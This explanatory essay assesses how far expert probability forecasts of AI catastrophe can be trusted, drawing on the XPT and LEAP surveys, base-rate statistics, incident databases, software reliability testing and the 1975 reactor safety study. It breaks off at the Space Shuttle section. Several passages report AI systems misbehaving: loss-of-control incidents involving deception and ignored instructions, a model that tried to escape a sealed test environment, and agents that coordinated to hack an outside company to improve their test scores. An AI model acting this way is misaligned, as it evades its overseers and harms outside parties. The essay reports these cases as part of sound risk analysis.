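# Can expert forecasts of rare, high-impact AI disasters be trusted?

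## What do experts forecast about AI disasters, and what would make a forecast trustworthy?

Forecasts of AI disasters are estimates of how likely AI is to cause serious harm by a certain date, usually given as percentages. The harms include software errors that disable a power grid, cyberattacks and weapons that people develop with AI's help, and AI systems that escape human control. Researchers and experienced forecasters publish these estimates, and governments, companies and newspapers quote them. The worst of these events have never happened, so nobody can calculate their likelihood from how often they have occurred, and the estimates come largely from asking people what they think.

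The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve people's predictions, has run two large exercises of this kind. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place in 2022. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and asks roughly the same people new questions about once a month.

### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 70%, and the general public gave 35%.

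The institute also asked when such an event would come if it does happen. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' probability that the event happens at all gives about a 31% chance by 2035 and 15 or 16% by 2031. These figures are rough because multiplying two medians does not give exactly the median expert's forecast. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

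The institute counted an event as a "catastrophe" only if it kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%, which is about twelve times as high for 2030 and five times as high for the two later dates.

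Neither set of figures includes the chance that its scenario comes true, so a forecaster has to weight each figure by the likelihood of its scenario to get an overall risk. Someone who accepted the medians for 2100 and assumed that progress would be either slow or rapid would put the overall risk at 6% if the two were equally likely, or at 2.8% if rapid progress had a 10% chance.

Four years earlier, the XPT's participants had estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size, without assuming any particular pace of progress. They also estimated the probability of extinction, which the organisers defined as a human population below 5,000. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median forecasts were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction from AI. The medians for the tournament's AI experts were 12% and 3%.

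| Exercise and event | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP 2026, AI catastrophe if progress is slow | Experts | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP 2026, AI catastrophe if progress is rapid | Experts | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT 2022, AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT 2022, AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT 2022, extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
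| XPT 2022, extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' forecast of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 is a one in a million chance, and their 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about one in 260.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants who were willing to answer more questions to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the same people's median of 0.225% for extinction from AI in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is loose because the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause.

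Both exercises also collected forecasts of the total risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median domain expert in the XPT (a person with professional knowledge of one of the risks) gave a 20% chance of some catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%, and they considered nuclear weapons, at 4%, a more likely cause of catastrophe than AI. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 15% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total risk, and the median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

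### Who took part, and how each exercise worked

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The panel launched with 339 experts. The project's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take the surveys. Participants give numerical forecasts and write out their reasons. Over the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

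Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s. The rest qualified by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The tournament and the website both dealt mainly with geopolitics.

The XPT required more of its participants. Its organisers advertised it under another name, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and promised to team superforecasters with subject experts on questions looking from under three years to more than thirty years ahead. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats in general.

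Participants went through four stages, in which they revised their own forecasts and debated them in writing with a team. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy, hoping that good arguments would bring the two camps closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither camp materially changed the other's views in four months.

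It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when the answer won't be known until 2100, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for every date after 2030. Each forecaster gave a personal probability and also predicted what the other experts and the other superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the groups' answers best earned the best scores. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard now, but it rewards them for knowing other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

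### What the numbers mean

A *probability forecast* is a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event happens by a given date. "A 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow" qualifies if everyone agrees on which rain gauge to use, but "it might rain" is too vague. The definition can decide whether an event counts. In its ninth wave, LEAP also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

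*Elicitation* means getting probabilities from people by asking them questions. For example, a homeowner might ask three builders how likely they are to finish by Christmas. The builders will probably answer differently if they know that a contract depends on what they say.

A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per case. If three in every thousand houses in a town caught fire last year, the base rate is 0.3%. The *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply that rate. The owner of a thatched cottage might count only thatched cottages, and would get a different rate. For some of LEAP's questions, a base rate is more or less available. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, and a forecaster can start from those figures and adjust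 them. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Forecasters have no such record to start from when they estimate the chance that an AI kills a tenth of humanity.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 30 of them.

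*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance in the process itself. Before a coin toss, the outcome is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, only ignorance is left, yet a sensible person gives heads a 50% probability both times. When a question asks for a quantity, forecasters can show how unsure they are. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert answered 18%, with a one-in-four chance that the true figure would fall below 9%. A yes-or-no question about catastrophe gets a single probability, which doesn't show how much the expert knows. An expert who answers 5% may have a detailed picture of the future in which one in twenty scenarios ends in catastrophe, or may have almost no idea and have picked a small number.

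The meaning of 5% is also unclear here, because this century happens only once. People use such numbers to mean at least three things.

One is a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects the event. Degrees of belief are personal, but they must be logically consistent. Extinction cannot be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it, and a disaster by 2030 cannot be more likely than the same disaster by 2050. The medians in the table satisfy both rules, but so would many other sets of numbers, so consistency is not enough to choose among them.

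A probability can also be read as a betting rate. Someone who thinks an event is 10% likely should be willing to pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. Thinking in bets discourages careless forecasts, because they would cost the forecaster money. But it works poorly for the gravest risks, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on human extinction, and most people who bought a ticket today on an event in 2100 would die before it paid out.

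The last reading treats a 5% probability as a frequency among similar cases, so that about one in twenty situations like this one ends in disaster. House insurers use probabilities this way. For AI, the forecaster must first decide which cases count as similar. They could pick new technologies in general, weapons programmes, or encounters between a stronger power and a weaker one, and each choice gives a different rate. Alternatively, one can group the forecaster's own statements and check whether about one in twenty of the things they called 5% likely came true. This version of the frequency reading is calibration again, and it can include an event that will never repeat.

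### Four tests of trust

The most familiar reason to trust a forecaster is **a record of accuracy on similar questions**, meaning that the events they forecast happened about as often as they predicted. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, which differ from the XPT's questions about dates up to 78 years away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions now have known answers, and all 38 are short-run.

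**A trustworthy forecast should change little when the question is reworded.** An expert who holds a real opinion about a risk should give about the same answer to "what percentage?" as to "one chance in how many?". Answers may differ when the questions are about different events, such as catastrophe and extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists three known weaknesses of expert surveys: framing (the wording pushes the answer), anchoring (people stay close to a number they have just seen) and selection bias (those who reply differ from those who do not). It suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly, as LEAP does, may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, concedes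 that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

**A forecast should rest on evidence that others can inspect.** In the same interview, Karger contrasts a short-run index of retail sales, used by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where Karger also works, with a "black box number" from a group of strangers on the internet. The bank's staff can state exactly which data go into the index and how the model turns them into a forecast. A policymaker who receives the black box number has nothing comparable to inspect. Written reasons help, and both LEAP and the XPT collected many of them. But they meet this test only if another person can follow them from the evidence to something near the stated probability and see which new fact would change it.

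**Usefulness for a decision.** A forecast can be rough and still good enough to act on. Suppose that insuring a $300,000 house costs $900 a year. Leaving aside the owner's dislike of risk, the policy is worth buying if the yearly chance of losing the house exceeds 0.3%. Two surveyors who put that chance at 1% and 5% should therefore both recommend it. If the policy cost $9,000, the threshold would be 3% and their advice should differ. The same reasoning applies to the XPT's median forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, which were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. Either figure would justify a precaution worth taking at any risk above 1%, but only the experts' figure would justify one worth taking only above 5%.

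The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests they may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the margin, whatever the size of the risk.

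## What can past events and testing tell us about disasters that have not happened?

No AI system has killed a million people. Statistical methods for estimating the chance of something that has never happened show that we can learn little about the risk from a short record without a disaster. Some people take the record as a sign that forecasts of 5% or 10% are far too high. Others answer that the dangerous systems don't exist yet, so the past is irrelevant.

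### Ten years without a disaster

If we treat the past ten years as the period in which an AI event could have killed more than a million people, the record is ten years without one. The simplest calculation finds the highest yearly chance that still fits this record. If the chance is *p* every year, the probability of ten years without such an event is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 26%. Any higher yearly chance would make the record less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 26% the 95% upper bound. This bound is very high, and every yearly chance below it, including zero, also fits the record.

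Estimating the probability of a disaster from past events requires an assumption about that probability before looking at the record. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every yearly probability between 0 and 100% is equally plausible at the start. Under his rule, the probability that *n* years without a disaster will be followed by another *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After ten such years, the probability of five more is 11/16, which leaves a 5/16, or 31%, chance of a disaster in the next five years. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, starts with more weight on probabilities near 0 and near 100%, and gives 18% for the same record.

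It also matters which years are counted. Software has been in wide use for about 60 years without killing a million people. Someone who sees AI as another form of software can count all of those years, while someone who thinks AI became a different kind of thing with ChatGPT in late 2022 can count only four.

| Clean years counted | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance | Next five years, Laplace's rule | Next five years, Jeffreys prior |
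|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (since ChatGPT) | 53% | 50% | 32% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% | 18% |
| 60 (all software) | 5% | 8% | 4% |

The five-year estimates run from 4% to 50%, and the whole spread comes from choices the forecaster made before considering any evidence about how AI works. Laplace's rule would also give a ten-year-old brand of toothpaste a 31% chance of causing a disaster within five years. Nobody would believe that figure, because people know what toothpaste is and how it could hurt someone. A sensible forecast about AI has to draw on similar knowledge of what AI is and how it could cause harm, which a count of years without a disaster doesn't provide.

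The record is a little more useful for comparing forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of such an event in the next five years, another gives 1%, and both figures would also have applied to the past decade. The probability of ten years without an event was then 81% under the 10% forecast (0.9 × 0.9) and 98% under the 1% forecast. The record favours the lower forecast by about 1.2 to 1, which would move an undecided observer from 50:50 to 55:45. Rejecting the 10% forecast at the usual 95% level would take about 142 years without an event. The record is stronger evidence against a 50% forecast, which gave only a 25% probability of a decade without an event.

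All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year, which hardly anyone who worries about AI believes. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 about twelve times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. If the danger comes from systems that nobody has built, we have no years of experience with them. Laplace's rule then gives an 83% chance of a catastrophe in the next five years, but that figure comes only from the rule's starting assumption.

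### The reference class dispute

Choosing between 10 years of AI and 60 years of software means choosing a reference class, and some critics think no good one exists for the gravest forecasts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event to have one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past events are a better guide to some forecasts than to others. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might shift by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer counts, but that is good enough for setting premiums. For geopolitical events, it is much less clear which past cases to count, and they consider the choice far less clear still for human extinction caused by AI. Other people have proposed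 animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where they see most of the uncertainty.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, had already answered a similar complaint about Greece, which in 2015 seemed likely to become the first country to leave the euro. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Each of these has happened before, so the forecaster can work out a rate for each. If the rates are close together, it hardly matters which class of past events the forecaster chooses. If they are far apart, the forecaster at least learns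 how uncertain the answer is. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that every event is unique in some way, so that uniqueness depends on how one defines the class.

Forecasters who use Tetlock's methods did very well in the IARPA tournament. But according to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the organisers chose questions about events that experts had judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. The historical record usually contains many similar events. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. They add that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping.

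They also have a good reply to anyone who wants to do without probabilities altogether. A government cannot prepare for every frightening scenario, and when it ignores one, it is judging that scenario to be improbable. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that governments don't worry much about alien invasions.

I would not treat the dispute as all or nothing, and neither side's argument requires it.

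How much past events can tell us depends on the disaster. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage has several decent reference classes, such as past cyberattacks, power failures and software faults. There is no decent reference class for human extinction, because it has never happened. Every candidate consists of either animal extinctions or smaller human disasters, and so leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know. Forecasters can still use Tetlock's method in principle, but the rates from different classes may differ so much that they don't rule out anyone's forecast.

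### From small events to large ones

Forecasters can sometimes use a long record of small events to estimate the risk of large ones that have not happened. Asteroid impacts are the standard example, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept it. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any that people have witnessed, and estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. The method works because the same physics governs small and large impacts, and because asteroids behave the same way from one decade to the next.

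Extrapolating from past events works much less well where people are involved. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries it on terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The deaths follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack rarer by a roughly constant factor. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

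titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously. The attacks cover about three powers of ten in size, and the extrapolation adds seven more. If the line bent down even slightly, the answer would be a thousand times lower or less. The slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period of the study. Over seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

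Power laws create another difficulty because they make losses *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few events do most of the damage. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so the tallest of a thousand people is only a little taller than the tallest of a hundred. But if disasters ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, a disaster that breaks the record has a one in ten chance of being at least ten times as large as the old record, and a one in a hundred chance of being at least a hundred times as large. An enormous loss can therefore follow decades of moderate ones, and the average of past losses will usually underestimate the expected loss.

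The largest losses from software so far are roughly a tenth of LEAP's $100 billion threshold. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, a firm that analyses outages for insurers, estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

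These two cases allow only a rough estimate of the chance of a $100 billion software failure. If they were the only software failures in ten years to cost more than $5 billion, the yearly rate of such failures is 0.2. A $100 billion failure is 20 times as large. If frequency falls in proportion to size, a failure that large has a yearly rate of 0.01 and about a 21% chance of happening by the end of 2050. If frequency falls with the square root of size, the chance is 66%, and if it falls with size to the power of 1.5, the chance is 5%. Two events are too few to show how quickly frequency falls with size, so they cannot settle which of these estimates is right. The median expert's 62% falls within this range, but the comparison is loose because LEAP's question also counts events with 50 deaths and little damage, and it requires AI to have driven the harm. AI caused neither NotPetya nor the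 CrowdStrike outage.

Deaths caused by AI provide even less evidence. titotal notes that there are too few to establish a trend, and that a trend line would probably give a very low chance of extinction anyway. It would describe today's AI, but the worry is about systems decades ahead.

### What the incident counts measure

Several groups now collect reports of AI incidents, and the counts have risen fast. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a rising count is hard to interpret because it depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. Reports of harmful chatbot conversations could double because the chatbots have become worse, but also because journalists have become more interested or twice as many people are using chatbots, neither of which makes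 each conversation more dangerous.

Their own case study shows how unstable the numbers can be. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some entries cover many cases, and the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people and three reported safety tests. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from the other three, which drew on broader sources such as a statement by OpenAI about its users. Under the framework, analysts should give no estimate when a plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 and there is no better evidence.

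News coverage also distorts which incidents get into the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. Comparing one year with the next cancels out this bias only if it stays constant, and it may change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect.

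The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, collects reports of AI systems that deceive users, ignore instructions or escape control. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the exact numbers as 306 in July and 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 for the year so far.

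Nobody outside the AI companies can say what share of all cases the 1,664 reports represent. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looked for similar behaviour in posts on X, notes that many users never report what they see, others don't recognise it, and professional developers often can't share their transcripts. If one case in ten becomes public, there have been about 17,000 cases, and if one in a thousand does, there have been about 1.7 million.

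In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic. Many had not become public, most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. This total and the number of public reports measure different things, so dividing one by the other would not give a reporting rate. They still show that a forecaster who relies on public reports uses a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence.

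It is often unclear whether a cyberattack involved AI. The security writer Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a public tracker of attacks in which the hackers used AI or probably did. The tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents*, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It grades 146 of these 289 as confirmed. For another 110, a security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code, and for the other 33 the evidence is thin. Counting only the confirmed cases would roughly halve the total.

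Even if AI use is confirmed, it may not have made much difference to the attack. The AI Incident Database has a similar problem with other harms. For example, its incident 1697 involves a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. Whether that belongs in a base rate for AI disasters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

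The hacking tracker also shows how quickly data go out of date. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Forecasters therefore have less than two years of relevant cases, and any longer record has to include years when AI mostly helped people write messages and fake voices.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before they did harm. Analysts could use these records to estimate how often systems fail and, separately, how often a failure leads to harm. Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near misses for decades. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the few laws that require companies to report AI incidents cover a narrow set of cases and don't require authorities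 to publish the reports.

### What testing can establish

If the past is a poor guide, one could try to gather evidence by running a system for a long time and counting its failures. Engineers considered this for aircraft software, but Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing for very low failure rates would take far too long.

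The calculation is similar to the one for the ten clean years. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−λ*t*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, the test must be long enough that a program with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λ*t*) equal to 0.05 gives *t* = 3.0/λ, or about 3 billion hours. That is about 340,000 years without a failure, or 34 years if 10,000 copies run at once.

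Requirements like this are normal for life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli give the usual range as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. The software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. They observed that a program that passes a test of any length without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Laplace's rule gives the same answer, since it puts the chance of *n* more successes after *n* successes at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is close to one half when *n* is large.

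Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could shorten testing with methods such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing, so the method saves almost no time.

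Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it predicts. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Even if a test ran for a century without a shared failure, the true rate of shared failures could still be a thousand times higher than independence implies.

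These limits don't apply to all software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test ten inputs a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. AI models are also quick to test. By the same arithmetic as before, about 300,000 clean runs would show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, and Mills reports that companies already do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. But a model that fails once in 100,000 tasks and handles 100 million tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day. Testing on this scale can therefore measure common failures quite well, but it provides almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in a decade of worldwide use.

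The calculations above are harder to apply to systems that learn their behaviour from data, because they assume that test inputs resemble those in actual use and that the chance of failure stays the same. An aircraft's control software receives a limited set of signals from known sensors, whereas a general-purpose AI model can receive any text a person can write, and people keep finding new uses for it. Some users deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail, so its failures don't occur at random. Each new version also starts with no track record. And because millions of copies share the same flaws, one bad input can affect many of them at once, much as a single CrowdStrike update affected many computers.

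The methods that engineers use for reactors and aircraft, such as fault trees, assume that people can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors.

Test results also depend on the situation testers set up. Mills cites an Anthropic report in which the model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sealed-off test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that it had designed the tasks so that the model could solve them only by escaping. The 1.5% is a measured rate for those tasks, but nobody knows how often ordinary users put the model in a comparable position.

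Unexpected failures sometimes happen during testing itself. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Mills, hundreds of AI agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the most severe the company had seen. Some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off because the testing was unusual and the model was unreleased. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Axios that they have limited confidence that anyone can prevent all such behaviour, since a model may get around its restrictions in a way no human had thought of.

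## How did earlier expert forecasts of technological disasters turn out?

Some expert forecasts of technological disasters are now old enough to check. Three are well documented: a 1975 calculation of how often American nuclear reactors would melt down, NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle, and the warnings that computers would fail at the start of 2000. The reactor estimate was probably somewhat too low. NASA managers' estimates were too low by a factor of roughly a thousand, and most of the published warnings about 2000 greatly overstated the danger.

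### Reactor meltdowns

In 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial reactors and some 200 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). No core had melted, so there was no base rate for meltdowns. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission had polled experts in the 1950s about an accident in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment building all failed. From their answers, it estimated the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

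The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the new regulator, published the next estimate in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people on the study for three years, at a cost of some $4 million. They traced thousands of possible routes to a meltdown and calculated the chance of each from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves and from the likelihood of human error. The total was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980.

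The Reactor Safety Study estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people. Its charts gave the uncertainty in such probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

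Critics attacked these calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the NRC's blog, recounts that Lewis's group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to a reassuring summary that ignored the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, but it was sure that the error bounds were too narrow.

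*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the industry's analysts at Science Applications, Inc., concluded that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so the two sides agreed that WASH-1400 had understated its uncertainty.

The NRC accepted Lewis's findings and told its staff to be careful with the method. Two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important, and the accident restored the study's reputation. Very little radioactivity escaped, which also fitted the forecast.

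The timing of the accident fitted the study's estimate less well. By then, American reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years since the study came out, so the estimate implied about a 1% chance of a meltdown in that time. If the true rate was five times higher, the chance was still only 5%. Even so, an industry-side paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), argued from operating experience that the study could not have underestimated the chance of a core melt. The paper came out before engineers had looked inside the damaged reactor, which they first did in 1982 by lowering a camera into it.

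Several decades of operation now give a better test. The totals below are rough and leave out smaller episodes of fuel damage.

| Reactors counted | Reactor-years so far | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial reactors | about 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Light-water reactors worldwide | about 16,000 | 0.8 | 4, in two accidents |
| All power reactors worldwide | about 20,000 | 1 | 5, in three accidents |

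Rasmussen's team studied only light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to sustain the chain reaction. These reactors have had four meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Chernobyl, in 1986, is not included because its reactor had a different design. Four meltdowns amount to one in about 4,000 reactor-years, which is five times the rate estimated in 1975 and at the edge of a factor-of-five error. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives one accident in 8,000 reactor-years, and if the 1975 estimate was right, there was still about a 19% chance of two or more accidents.

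The study's weakest claim was that its list of accidents was complete enough. Rasmussen's team admitted that nobody could prove they had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. In a later study of five American plants, the NRC listed problems that analysts had recognised less well in 1975. Seals on the coolant pumps could fail, systems that looked separate could depend on each other, and one cause could disable several safeguards together. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup power for several reactors, and three melted down within a week. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and floods, but they calculated the national risk by multiplying the chance of a meltdown at one reactor by 100. This gives the right average number of meltdowns but doesn't show that several could happen at the same site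 at about the same time.

The later record is also an imperfect test of the 1975 plants. Rasmussen's team warned readers not to extend its figure to the year 2000, because they expected newer reactors to be safer. American operators changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island and have not had another meltdown since. Even so, an estimate within about a factor of five is a good result for an event that had never happened. Lewis was also right, because the stated uncertainty only just covers what happened.

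### The Space Shuttle

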